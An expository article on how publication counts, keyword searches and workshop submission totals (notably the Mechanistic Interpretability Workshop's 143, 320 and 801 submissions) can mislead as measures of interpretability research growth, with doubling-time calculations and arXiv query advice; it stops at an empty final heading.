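# Publication and workshop submission counts as indicators of growth in interpretability research

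## What submission and publication counts measure

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained AI model produces its outputs. No register lists the people who do it, so people usually estimate the field's growth by counting papers, and the result depends heavily on which papers they count. Submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop rose from 143 in 2024 to 801 in 2026, according to its program chairs, Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026), in *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*. But the proceedings of *BlackboxNLP*, an older workshop on interpreting language-processing models, contained 29 papers in 2019 and 33 in 2025. BlackboxNLP also invites work on mechanistic interpretability, so a difference in subject explains at most part of the gap.

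Researchers use several overlapping names for this work. Explainable AI (XAI) is the older and larger academic literature on explaining model decisions, much of it about which inputs mattered. For example, a bank could use LIME or SHAP, two standard XAI methods, to estimate how much an applicant's income, age and debts each pushed a model towards refusing a loan. Mechanistic interpretability studies a neural network's internal computations. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) gives the example of a curve detector, a feature inside an image model that responds to curves, and of the circuits that combine such features into more complex ones. Interpretability is the broadest term and covers both, along with work such as probing, in which researchers test whether they can read a property, such as whether a noun is plural, from a model's internal activity. Researchers were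 probing models before mechanistic interpretability had a name, and many now class the method as mechanistic.

Authors define these fields differently. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka treat mechanistic interpretability as a programme within XAI. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's abstract for the workshop's 2026 edition, describes the subject as "the study of how neural networks function", a definition that excludes very little. An author could reasonably submit a probing paper to a venue under any of the three names.

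### The path of a paper

Machine learning researchers often post papers to the preprint server arXiv before peer review. Volunteer moderators there check that a submission is scholarly work on a suitable subject, but they do not referee it. The paper may then go to a workshop, a conference, a journal, or several of these in turn.

A workshop is a small meeting attached to a large conference. ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, describes its workshops as a one-day "informal forum" for emerging questions, and wants them to focus more on new ideas and open problems than the main conference does. Organisers must apply each time, and the selection committee favours themes in their first or second year over long-running series. A workshop series can therefore skip a year or move to another conference. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop met at ICML in 2024, at NeurIPS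 (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) in 2025, and at ICML again in 2026.

The main conference is more formal. For its 2026 meeting, ICML asked for papers of up to eight pages, had reviewers judge them without knowing the authors' names, and publishes the accepted ones in its proceedings. It forbids submitting work that has already been published or is under submission to another conference or journal. The ban does not cover arXiv preprints or papers at workshops without published proceedings, so the same work can appear on arXiv, at such a workshop, and at the main conference.

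Journal publication adds another stage at which a paper can be counted. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the field's unsolved questions, appeared as a preprint in January 2025 and in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that September. Adding arXiv records to journal records will count it twice.

An archival workshop paper appears in published proceedings and cannot be published again elsewhere, while a non-archival paper can still be published at another venue. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* for 2026 invites archival papers of up to eight pages and non-archival abstracts of two pages, which may describe work that has already appeared elsewhere. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop is wholly non-archival. In *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), a notice to the workshop's mailing list, the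 organisers welcomed papers that ICML had already accepted and papers still under review at NeurIPS. Authors give up very little by submitting there, since they can still publish the same work elsewhere.

A single event can yield several counts of submitted and accepted papers. The 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop received 99 submissions, according to its proceedings, *The 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (Association for Computational Linguistics, 2025). The organisers accepted 57 of what they received: 28 full papers, 26 non-archival abstracts and three papers from a shared task, a competition on a set problem. The proceedings' table of contents has only 32 entries, made up of the full papers, the three competition papers and the organisers' overview of the competition. The online archive lists 33, presumably because it includes the front matter. A writer could therefore cite 99, 57, 33 or 28 as the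 number of papers at BlackboxNLP 2025.

Acceptance counts also depend on factors that have little to do with the amount of research being done, such as how strict the reviewers are and how many posters fit in the room. The 2026 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop had room for roughly 200 posters at the conference venue, and Arditi and colleagues explain that the chairs created a tier of virtual posters to avoid turning away good papers for lack of space. Without that tier, acceptances would have levelled off at about 200, however many papers came in. Submission counts have no such limit, but they include papers that organisers reject before review (desk rejection) and papers that authors later withdraw. Comparing 801 submissions to one workshop with 33 items in the proceedings of another therefore mixes totals from different stages, which accounts for some of the contrast between the two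 series.

### Four meanings of growth

Growth in a research field can mean that more people work in it, that they spend more time and money on it, that they write more papers, or that they learn more. Paper counts measure only the number of papers, and how well they indicate the other kinds of growth depends on how closely all four move together.

Over long periods, the numbers of researchers and publications have grown at similar rates. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, combined four large databases and found that the scientific literature has grown by 4.10% a year, doubling every 17.3 years. They note that the number of researchers is an alternative measure of growth. *A Century of Science* (2017) reports faster growth after 1900, with the number of publishing authors doubling every 11 years and the number of publications every 12. *Coauthorship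 and citation in scientific publishing* (2013) also reports similar rates for the two in physics, so the average physicist's yearly number of papers stayed roughly constant or fell slightly. Over the same century, the average number of authors per paper rose from a little more than one to about four.

That last change complicates any statement about productivity. Fanelli and Larivière (2016), in *Researchers’ Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century*, studied more than 40,000 researchers and found that recent generations were listed on more papers in their first fifteen years than earlier ones. The increase disappears after adjusting for shared authorship. But all of these figures are averages over whole disciplines and many decades, so they are weak evidence that the numbers of researchers and papers changed together in one young subfield between 2024 and 2026.

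Effort is harder to infer from these counts. *The Memory of Science* (2016) treats the number of researchers, the amount of funding and the number of publications as separate quantities, and cites growth of 4% a year in coauthors per paper in the natural sciences over half a century. Larger teams suggest more labour behind each paper, though a coauthor's contribution may range from an afternoon's work to a year's. AI tools, by contrast, let one person produce a manuscript with much less labour. Arditi and colleagues think that these tools have probably played a significant part in the recent growth of their workshop and of the large AI conferences, alongside a real expansion of the research community, but they do not try to separate the two causes.

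Publication counts are least reliable as a measure of findings. Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, measured knowledge as the reduction of uncertainty in a network of papers linked by citations. By that measure, knowledge grew linearly while the networks grew exponentially. The result deserves some caution because it depends on one definition of knowledge, derived from citation patterns rather than an inventory of discoveries. Even so, inferring a fivefold increase in understanding from a fivefold increase in papers would require a strong argument.

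### Breaking a count into its factors

One equation connects the number of people in a field to the number of papers that reach a venue:

**counted submissions = researchers × papers per researcher × share that fits × share sent here × times counted**

*Researchers* are all the people who did interpretability work in the period, whatever they call it. *Papers per researcher* is the average number of different papers each of them wrote, with every paper divided among its authors, so a paper by four people adds a quarter to each person's count. Without this division, multiplying the two figures would overcount papers. For example, if two people wrote two papers together, each would be credited with two, giving a total of four instead of two.

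The *share that fits* is the fraction of those papers that match a workshop's call or, in a database search, carry the label in question. The *share sent here* is the fraction of the fitting papers whose authors chose this venue. Authors usually have other venues to choose from. In 2025, for example, the Actionable Interpretability workshop invited papers at ICML, where the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop did not run that year. *Times counted* is the average number of entries per distinct paper in the total. It equals one when every paper appears once, and rises when authors submit near-copies or when a total combines venues that list the same paper. For example, "Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains" appeared on both the ICML workshops' poster list and the BlackboxNLP programme in 2025.

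The equation is true by definition, so it explains nothing by itself, and the definitions determine which factor a change appears in. If "researchers" means only people who publish under the name mechanistic interpretability, authors who relabel their usual work with that name look like new arrivals in the field. Under the wider definition they were already counted as researchers, and the change appears in the share of papers that fit. An author who splits one result into two thin papers raises papers per researcher. The equation doesn't account for irrelevant papers that happen to contain a search phrase, so whoever does the counting has to remove them first. A count of proceedings needs one more factor, the share of submissions that the organisers accept for publication.

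The numbers in the following table are invented. They describe a workshop whose submissions rise fivefold while the number of researchers only doubles.

| Factor (invented numbers) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2.00 |
| Papers per researcher | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| Share that fits | 40% | 50% | 1.25 |
| Share sent here | 25% | 32% | 1.28 |
| Times counted | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
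| **Counted submissions** | **80** | **400** | **5.00** |

The number of researchers doubles, but no other factor in the table rises by more than 28%, an increase an observer could easily miss. Because the factors multiply, the four smaller increases turn that doubling into a fivefold rise. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied ratios add up, the extra researchers account for 43% of the growth.

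Submissions to a second workshop in the same invented field could stay flat. The number of papers that fit rises from 320 in the first year to 1,000 in the second. If the second workshop attracts 30% of them in the first year and 9.6% in the second, it receives 96 submissions each year. The same growth in a field can therefore occur alongside a rapid rise in submissions to one workshop and no change at another.

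The total alone does not show which factors changed. A rise from 80 to 400 could result from any combination of changes that multiply to five, including one in which the number of researchers stays the same. Evidence about each factor has to come from other sources, such as author lists, the wording of abstracts, and overlaps between programmes. The factors are also not independent, since a tool that makes papers easier to write may both increase the output of existing researchers and attract new ones.

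### Doubling time

Venues and databases differ in size, and their counts cover different periods. Doubling time puts their growth on a common scale. It is the time a count would take to double at its measured rate of growth:

**T = Δt × ln 2 / ln(N2/N1)**

N1 and N2 are the earlier and later counts, Δt is the time between them, and ln is the natural logarithm. A count that doubles every T years grows by a factor of 2^(Δt/T) over the interval, and solving for T gives the formula above. For example, if a venue receives 100 papers one year and 300 two years later, then T = 2 × 0.693 / 1.099, or 1.26 years, about 15 months.

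The doubling time depends on the interval between counts as well as the counts themselves. If the two invented totals were only 18 months apart, the doubling time would be about 11 months. The interval is easy to get wrong for workshops because their editions are unevenly spaced. The second and third editions of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, for example, were seven months apart. Two counts also give a doubling time whether or not growth was steady between them. A rise from 5 papers to 15 gives the same figure as a rise from 100 to 300 over the same period, although a handful of authors could have caused the smaller rise.

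Yearly and cumulative counts also need separate treatment. The 17.3-year doubling time that Bornmann and colleagues report is for the cumulative literature, meaning all papers published up to a given year. A venue that publishes 30 papers every year has a cumulative total of 30 after one year and 60 after two, so its total doubles even though its yearly output does not grow.

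## Counting papers by search term

A keyword count is the number of records in a database that match a search phrase in a given period. It takes only a few minutes to produce, but the searcher has to choose the database, the phrase, which part of each record to search, which subjects to include, which date to file each paper under and how to handle duplicates. These choices greatly affect the result. For mechanistic interpretability in 2024, published searches give totals as far apart as 23 and 257.

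### From a phrase to a total

A search can find only what its database includes. Scopus and Web of Science are subscription databases that mainly index journals and selected conference proceedings, and PubMed covers medicine and biology. Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar gather records from across the web, while arXiv holds only what authors have posted there. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) searched arXiv and Google Scholar for their review of the field's methods, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, to include work that journals had not yet published.

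Most databases match a phrase in quotation marks only where the words appear together and in order. Without quotation marks, a search for mechanistic interpretability can return a paper with "mechanistic" in one sentence and "interpretability" in another. Exact phrases that are near-synonyms can still return very different totals. In Web of Science, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 64 publications for 2024 under "interpretable artificial intelligence" and 960 under "interpretable machine learning".

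A searcher also has to decide whether to include narrower terms. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) assigned topic labels to 80,814 papers accepted at five large AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. The label "reinforcement learning" (training a model by reward) fits about 595 of the papers from 2025. Adding subtopics such as deep and offline reinforcement learning raises the total to about 1,202. Either number is reasonable, but if a trend line switches from the first to the second, the count will appear to double only because the definition changed.

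Searching titles alone gives the shortest list, because many authors put the finding in the title and name the method in the abstract. A full-text search gives the longest, since it includes papers that mention the phrase only once, perhaps in their references. Most counts in this literature use the title and abstract together. A subject filter can then remove papers from unrelated disciplines. On arXiv, for instance, a search can cover only the machine learning and language-processing categories, but it would miss an interpretability paper about protein models that was filed under biology.

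Databases date papers differently. arXiv records the date the first version was submitted, whereas a journal index records the publication date, so a December 2024 preprint published in a journal the next spring counts toward 2024 in one and 2025 in the other. Databases also keep adding papers from a given year after that year ends. Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, gathered papers in December 2022 and warned that readers might have to treat 2022 as a partial year because some conferences had yet to release their proceedings. Without a retrieval date, a count is therefore hard to compare with others.

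Combining results from different searches produces duplicates, as combining databases does. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a July 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, tracks arXiv papers on 23 topics, some of which are part of others. For example, activation steering (changing a model's behaviour by editing its internal activity) is a branch of interpretability, so adding the two totals counts many papers twice. The post's author avoided this by running a single query with all the search phrases joined by "or", which returns each paper once, however many of the phrases it contains.

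### Missed papers and false matches

Every keyword count contains two errors. Missed papers are relevant but lack the phrase, and false matches contain the phrase but concern something else. One equation connects them to the total:

**count = relevant papers × share found ÷ share of matches that are relevant**

*Recall* is the share of a field's papers that a search finds, and *precision* is the share of the search results that belong to the field. If a field produces 1,000 papers in a year and a search returns 300 of them along with 100 papers on other subjects, recall is 30%, precision is 75%, and the count is 1,000 × 0.30 ÷ 0.75, or 400.

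That count is far too low, but it could still measure growth correctly. If the field doubles to 2,000 papers while recall and precision stay the same, the count also doubles, to 800. But a change in recall or precision can distort the measured growth. If recall rises from 30% to 45% as the field doubles, perhaps because more authors have taken up the label, the count triples to 1,200. Inferring growth from a keyword count therefore assumes that recall and precision stayed about the same from year to year, and few published counts include a check of that assumption.

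A search can return mostly irrelevant papers. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a survey of interpretability in natural language processing (NLP), searched Semantic Scholar for terms such as "NLP interpretability" and retrieved 14,676 papers. It then used a language model to select those that dealt with text and proposed, used or discussed an interpretability method. Only 2,009 papers, about 14%, met both criteria. One researcher checked a sample of 100 papers by hand and found that 96% of those the model had marked as relevant were relevant. Counting every search result would have overstated the number of relevant papers about sevenfold.

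### The Web of Science and Scopus counts

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka ran the most detailed published search for mechanistic interpretability in citation databases. They searched Scopus, Web of Science and PubMed in the spring of 2025, putting every phrase in quotation marks. The table shows their Web of Science results. The figures for the first three phrases date from 8 May 2025; the article gives no separate date for the last two.

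| Search phrase in Web of Science | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "explainable artificial intelligence" | 934 | 1,274 | 1,963 |
| "interpretable artificial intelligence" | – | 51 | 64 |
| "trustworthy artificial intelligence" | – | 58 | 76 |
| "mechanistic interpretability" | 3 | 9 | 23 |
| "mechanistic interpretation" AND "machine learning" | 1 | 2 | 5 |

*A dash marks a year for which the article gives no figure.*

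By these counts, the literature on explainable AI, the older term, was 85 times as large as the literature on mechanistic interpretability in 2024, but the latter was growing much faster. From 2022 to 2024, the yearly total for mechanistic interpretability rose 7.7-fold, doubling about every eight months, while the total for explainable AI doubled in about 22 months. The eight-month estimate depends on a 2022 count of only three papers, however. If the database had held five for that year, the doubling time would have been 11 months.

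The figure of 23 is also uncertain. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka give it in one passage as the count for the phrase alone and in another as the count for the phrase combined with "machine learning". They also report that the phrase alone returned a total of 24 papers on 17 April 2025, yet the three yearly figures in the table add up to 35. A later search date or different search fields could explain the gap, but Kowalska and Kwaśnicka do not address it. The 2024 figure is best read as "a couple of dozen".

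Kowalska and Kwaśnicka based their main results on a Scopus search that included preprints and covered 2015 to 2025, with data retrieved on 17 April 2025. They present the results in charts and don't give yearly figures in the text. One chart compares explainable, interpretable and trustworthy AI, and explainable AI dominates. The other has one line for "mechanistic interpretability" alone and a lower line for the phrase together with "machine learning". They describe notable growth since 2020, which they connect to the introduction of the term for work on neural networks. The 2025 counts cover only three and a half months, so a drop that year would not be evidence of a decline.

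They attribute the gap between the two lines to false matches, which they call "broadness". Biologists, physicists and engineers have long used "mechanistic" for explanations of how a system's parts produce its behaviour, so a model in those disciplines can be mechanistic and interpretable without involving any study of a neural network's internals. The problem was worst in PubMed, where most results concerned mechanistic explanations in medicine. Their example is a study of glioblastoma, a brain cancer, that combined machine learning with mechanistic models of the disease. They added "machine learning" to the query to screen out other disciplines, but a paper like this could easily contain that phrase too. They left PubMed out of the results because they would have had to check it by hand.

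Their other problem, "exclusion", is that a search misses relevant papers. Some researchers do work that fits the definition of mechanistic interpretability but don't know the term or choose not to use it. Others use methods, such as probing, that were only later called "mechanistic". Narrowing the query makes this worse. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka tried adding "neural networks" instead of "machine learning" and judged that the search missed too much.

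Searching for the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" undercounts older work the most. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, includes in its history a good deal of research that predates the term. In 2015, for example, Karpathy and colleagues inspected the neurons of a text-processing network one by one and found some that tracked brackets, quotation marks or the length of a line. A researcher who did this today would very probably call it mechanistic interpretability. A phrase search finds almost no such papers from 2015, so the field appears to have started from nothing around 2020.

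### Why the 2024 total is so small

The first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop received 143 submissions, about six times the 23 publications that Web of Science lists worldwide for that year.

Most of the workshop's papers could not have entered Web of Science that year. The workshop is non-archival, so its papers would enter the database only if their authors also published them in a journal or an archival conference, usually months later and perhaps under a different year. The ratio of 23 to 143 still does not measure how much the database misses, because the 143 submissions include rejected papers and could include papers that never used the phrase.

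Web of Science also seems to be missing conference papers. Khanbayov and Kurban label 27 papers accepted in 2024 at the five conferences they studied as "mechanistic interpretability", slightly more than Web of Science returned for all the journals and conferences it covers. The methods differ, because Khanbayov and Kurban used software to extract key phrases from titles and author keywords and then merged variants under standard labels. Still, a database with full coverage of those conferences should have returned clearly more than 27 papers, since it would also include journals and smaller meetings. Indexing delays may explain part of the shortfall, because NeurIPS, one of the five, met in December 2024, only four or five months before the search.

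Paper counts also miss research that is never published as a conventional paper. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that much of the field's work has appeared on blogs and forums, which research databases do not list. Some of this work has been very influential. In May 2024, the AI company Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which its researchers applied sparse autoencoders to one of the company's commercial models. These are small networks that separate a model's tangled internal activity into features that people can more easily read. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* includes the work among the main interpretability results of that period. Anthropic published it on its own website, so counts from Web of Science and arXiv do not include it.

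There is little reason to expect the omitted share of research to stay constant, which makes the count a less reliable measure of growth. As a young field gains acceptance, its researchers may move from forums to conferences and journals, and a citation database will then record growth even if the amount of work stays level. The rise from 3 to 23 combines an increase in research with an increase in the share that reaches indexed venues, and the count can't separate the two.

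### Collections built by hand

Researchers who study explainable AI ran into the same problems earlier, and some of them responded by checking the papers themselves. Their collections end in 2020 and 2022, too early to cover the recent rise, so they are now useful mainly for showing how inaccurate a plain keyword search is.

Jacovi built a set of 5,199 papers in five steps. He began with 20 keywords, among them "xai", "interpretability", "feature importance" and "saliency", and used Semantic Scholar to match them against titles and abstracts. Requiring only one match let in too many irrelevant papers, so he required at least two. This produced 3,101 papers, and in a random sample of 100 he judged 99 to be correct. He then added 766 papers from reading lists that other people had compiled. Third, he went through the 2,000 works that the collection cited most often and picked out those on explainable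 AI by hand, which added 648. Next he followed citations and references from every paper in the set until he found no new papers that passed the two-keyword test, which added 709. Finally, he removed 25 papers that did not belong.

The first search had almost perfect precision but supplied only about 60% of the final collection, so a count can consist almost entirely of relevant papers and still miss a large part of the literature. The 709 papers from the fourth step are the most surprising, because they passed the same keyword test as the original 3,101, yet the first search did not return them. Apparently, a search can miss papers that match its query, at least with the tool that Jacovi used.

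His method is also biased, as he acknowledges, towards computer science, influential papers and authors who use the standard terms. The bias towards influential papers is the most serious problem for measuring growth, because new papers have had little time to collect citations. A search that follows citations therefore finds older work more easily and tends to undercount the most recent years.

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) used a narrower search for *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. On 4 May 2021, they searched DBLP, a database of computer science publications, for papers from twelve leading conferences between 2014 and 2020 whose titles contained words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". They found 606 papers, and 494 remained after they removed workshop papers, tutorials and other companion material. They then kept only the 361 papers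 that were original work and introduced, applied or evaluated a method for explaining a machine learning model. These steps excluded about two-fifths of the matches, even though the search was limited to titles from computer science conferences.

The remaining set included five papers from 2014 and three from 2015. The yearly count then rose steadily from 2016, with a marked jump in 2018. Nauta and colleagues point out that the set overall does not show the exponential growth that Adadi and Berrada found in an earlier literature survey, although the papers from the ACL and ICML conferences do.

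The two surveys differed in too many other ways for the comparison to show that false matches created the exponential curve. A fixed list of twelve conferences can understate growth because it leaves out every new venue, and a growing subject often spreads to new venues. Excluding workshop papers can also understate growth. A title search may also miss early work, and Nauta and colleagues suggest that terms such as "explainable AI" may not yet have been in use in 2014 and 2015. The comparison does show that two reasonable ways of counting the same literature can disagree about both its size and the shape of its growth.

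### Yearly counts from arXiv

arXiv is a better place to count interpretability research than a journal index because so much of it appears first as a preprint. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which has the longest published series, searched titles and abstracts for mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders and probing, restricted the results by subject category, and dated each paper by its submission. The data run to June 2026. The table compares this series with the two shorter ones.

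| Count | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, three topics (*A Genealogy of AI Safety*) | 34 | 69 | 81 | 125 | 257 | 657 |
| Five conferences, topic label (Khanbayov and Kurban) | – | – | – | 13 | 27 | 100 |
| Web of Science, exact phrase (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka) | – | – | 3 | 9 | 23 | – |

*A dash marks a year for which the source gives no figure.*

The arXiv total rose about 19-fold in five years, a doubling time of 14 months. Growth was uneven, although the post describes it as a steady exponential rise. The count doubled in 2021, grew by only 17% in 2022, and then grew faster each year. In 2025 it reached 2.6 times the 2024 figure, a doubling time of about nine months. The post treats 2026 as incomplete, and its text gives no interpretability total for the half-year.

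All three series rise steeply, and the two narrow ones rise faster. Between 2022 and 2024, the Web of Science count grew 7.7-fold and the arXiv count 3.2-fold. Between 2023 and 2025, the conference label count also grew 7.7-fold, compared with 5.3-fold for arXiv. Small starting numbers partly explain the faster growth. The narrow counts probably also grew faster because they depend on a single label that more authors were adopting in those years, while the arXiv query also picks up papers that name only a method.

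The wider query has weaknesses too. An earlier version included the word "interpretability" by itself, which matched so much general machine learning work that dropping it cut the count severalfold. The remaining terms can still match irrelevant papers. "Probing" is an ordinary English verb that could appear in a title on any subject. Sparse autoencoders grew out of decades of research on compact ways of encoding data, as Barez and colleagues explain, so an older paper could describe one without trying to explain any model. False matches probably make up a larger share of the early totals, because there was little interpretability work then. If so, the number of relevant papers grew somewhat faster than the totals did.

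Earlier versions of the post's data had a different fault. The author widened the queries with each update, adding synonyms and searching abstracts as well as titles, and concedes that much of the apparent growth came from the wider search. The final version fixes this by applying one method to the whole period from 2015 to 2026. Any series extended year by year could have the same fault, since later totals may come from broader queries than earlier ones.

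Nobody appears to have published a yearly arXiv count through 2026 for the exact phrase "mechanistic interpretability" on its own. A reader can produce one in an afternoon. arXiv has a public interface for automated searches, and a query for 2024 looks like this:

`abs:"mechanistic interpretability" AND submittedDate:[202401010000 TO 202412312359]`

The first part restricts the search to abstracts, and the second to papers first submitted in that year. The response includes the total number of matches. Repeating the query with different dates gives the whole series, and a few precautions make it much more useful:

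1. Run every year's query on the same day, and publish the query and the date with the results.
2. For 2026, compare the months so far with the same months of 2025. Setting a partial year beside a full one makes growth look slower than it is.
3. Run a second series that adds close variants, such as "mechanistically interpretable" and "mechanistic interpretation", and a third that adds the names of methods, such as "sparse autoencoder" and "activation patching". Join the phrases with OR in one query, so that each paper counts once.
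4. Read a random sample of about 100 abstracts from each year and note how many are relevant. If 80 are, the true share probably lies between 72% and 88%, which is precise enough to reveal a large change between years.

Missed papers are harder to estimate because the search does not return them. One approach is to start from a list that someone compiled without using the phrase, such as the papers accepted at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, then look up each paper on arXiv and record whether its abstract contains "mechanistic interpretability". If the proportion were 50% in 2024 and 75% in 2026, to take invented figures, a threefold rise in the keyword count would correspond to only a twofold rise in papers. This method would somewhat overestimate the share of papers that the search finds in every year, because people who submit to a workshop with that name are more likely to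 use the phrase.

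## Submissions to the mechanistic interpretability workshops

Counting workshop submissions doesn't require a search phrase, because authors decide whether a paper belongs to the subject when they submit it, and the organisers can get the total from their submission system. For the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, Arditi and colleagues report 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. It is harder to judge how comparable these counts are, since the three meetings differ in time of year and continent.

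### Three editions in two years

The first workshop was held in Vienna on 27 July 2024, as part of ICML. Its seven organisers, most of them from universities, wanted to bring together researchers in industry and academia who were working on similar problems in separate circles, with slightly different notation and terminology. They asked for short papers of up to four pages or long papers of up to eight (ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2024). Submissions were open from 12 to 29 May, so most of the 143 papers probably came from people who already had nearly finished work.

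The series skipped NeurIPS 2024 and ICML 2025. On 13 July 2025 the organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) called for papers of up to four or nine pages, due on 22 August, for a workshop at NeurIPS in San Diego that December. The NeurIPS programme lists twelve organisers, five of whom had also run the first edition: Fazl Barez, Lawrence Chan, Atticus Geiger, Neel Nanda and Kayo Yin. The organisers first announced the date as Saturday 6 December, then sent a correction to the mailing list of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) explaining that NeurIPS had moved the workshop to the Sunday.

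The third Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop returned to ICML, in Seoul. In a notice dated 8 April 2026, the organisers set a submission deadline of 8 May and promised decisions by 12 June. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno planned the programme around a debate between "pragmatic" and "ambitious" approaches, which suggests that the field is old enough to have developed competing camps.

| Edition | Submission deadline | Meeting | Days from deadline to meeting | Submissions |
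|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2024, Vienna | 29 May 2024 | 27 July 2024 | 59 | 143 |
| NeurIPS 2025, San Diego | 22 August 2025 | 7 December 2025 | 107 | 320 |
| ICML 2026, Seoul | 8 May 2026 | 10 or 11 July 2026 | 63 or 64 | 801 |

### How fast submissions doubled

The deadline is the better date to use for growth rates because the count stops rising on that day, but organisers can extend it. A reminder that the organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) sent one day ahead still gave 22 August, so any extension that year would have come at the last minute. The 2024 and 2026 dates are those the organisers advertised. Small errors in these dates have little effect on the estimates. For example, if the 2026 organisers had allowed an extra week, the doubling time for the second interval would rise from 6.4 months to 6.6.

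| Interval | Increase | Doubling time by deadline | Doubling time by meeting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 to 2025 | 2.24-fold | 12.7 months | 14.1 months |
| 2025 to 2026 | 2.50-fold | 6.4 months | 5.3 months |
| 2024 to 2026 | 5.60-fold | 9.4 months | 9.4 months |

Submissions grew by a similar factor at each edition, to a little more than double the previous total. The first and second deadlines were 450 days apart and the second and third only 259, so the second increase happened about twice as fast.

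Using the meeting dates exaggerates the contrast. Submissions closed 15 weeks before the meeting for the middle edition, at NeurIPS, but only eight or nine weeks before for the two ICML editions. Dating the papers by the meeting therefore lengthens the first interval and shortens the second. The overall figure hardly changes, because the first and third editions had similar gaps between deadline and meeting.

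Arditi and colleagues describe the growth of their workshop, like that of the large AI conferences, as roughly exponential. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, but the doubling times for the two intervals differ by a factor of two. An exponential curve through the first and last totals gives about 427 submissions for August 2025, but the workshop received 320, a quarter fewer.

That isn't enough to reject an exponential trend either, because a single edition could fall short for reasons specific to that edition. Almost any rising curve can fit three points, including growth that speeds up continuously and steady growth with a one-off jump in 2026. If submissions had kept doubling every 12.7 months after August 2025, the third edition would have received about 510 papers, some 290 fewer than it did. Faster growth in research, AI-written manuscripts or a more convenient deadline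 could explain the difference.

Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of curve. Arditi and colleagues point out that two more doublings would bring the workshop to about 3,200 submissions, the scale of a small conference. It would reach that number by June 2027 at the pace of the latest interval, by late November 2027 at the overall pace, and by June 2028 at the pace of the first interval.

### What changed between editions

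Uneven gaps between editions affect both the calculation of doubling times and how much work authors have time to finish. If authors submit whatever they have in hand at the deadline, the length of the gap makes no difference, and the 320 submissions in 2025 and 801 in 2026 are directly comparable. If they instead submit everything they have finished since the previous edition, the 2025 edition collected almost 15 months of work, or about 22 papers a month, and the 2026 edition collected eight and a half months of work, or about 94 a month. Output would then have risen more than fourfold between the two, rather than 2.5-fold. The first case is probably closer to the truth, since few people want to present a year-old result at a workshop, but the short gap before the 2026 edition may still have held its total down.

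The calendar of the big conferences also affects workshop submission counts. NeurIPS takes submissions for its main programme in May, so many authors have a new, complete and correctly formatted manuscript when a workshop deadline falls in the same month. By late August, those manuscripts have been under review for three months. The organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) told authors when submissions opened that such manuscripts were still eligible, but some authors will have moved on to other work. An August deadline may therefore have lowered the 2025 total, which would make growth look too slow in the first interval and too fast in the second.

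Comparing the 2024 and 2026 editions avoids most of this problem, because both took place at ICML and had deadlines in May, almost exactly two years apart. The overall doubling time of 9.4 months is therefore the most dependable of the three.

It still includes the effects of publicity. The first edition had no predecessor, and a researcher with suitable work in the spring of 2024 could easily have missed the 17-day submission period. By 2026 the workshop had a mailing list and had held a well-attended second meeting. Some people who submitted in 2026 would also have submitted in 2024 if they had known about the event. Their submissions increase the share of papers sent to the workshop, not the amount of research. The eligibility rules also differed between editions.

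Authors had 40 days between the 2025 call and its deadline, but 30 between the April 2026 notice and the deadline in May, so longer notice doesn't explain the latest jump in submissions. The effect of location is harder to guess. Many of the field's best-known groups are in the United States and Britain, so a meeting in Seoul might have discouraged some authors, but it was also easier for researchers in East Asia to reach.

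### Why acceptances are a poor substitute

The first workshop accepted 93 papers, 65% of its submissions. For the third, the chairs added virtual posters to the roughly 200 that could be shown in the room.

Two acceptance rates have circulated for 2026, one of under 25% and one of 44%, the second from a decision email sent to authors. They could both be right if the lower rate counts only papers presented in person and the higher rate also counts virtual posters. With 801 submissions, slightly fewer than 200 in-person papers would give a rate just under 25%, and a rate of 44% would mean about 350 accepted papers, roughly 150 of them virtual. The 44% may also exclude the 59 papers that the chairs desk-rejected, in which case about 326 of the remaining 742 were accepted. This explanation is inferred only from the arithmetic, and the number of virtual posters would show whether it is correct.

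Whichever rate is correct, acceptances give a misleading growth rate:

| Measure | 2024 | 2026 | Increase | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 143 | 801 | 5.6-fold | 9 months |
| Accepted papers, if the 2026 rate was 44% of submissions | 93 | about 350 | 3.8-fold | 12 months |
| Papers with a place in the room | 93 | about 200 | 2.2-fold | 21 months |

The second list of accepted papers included a new virtual tier. A reader who had only the two lists and didn't know this could not tell how much of the rise came from the change in format.

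### A workshop or a conference of its own

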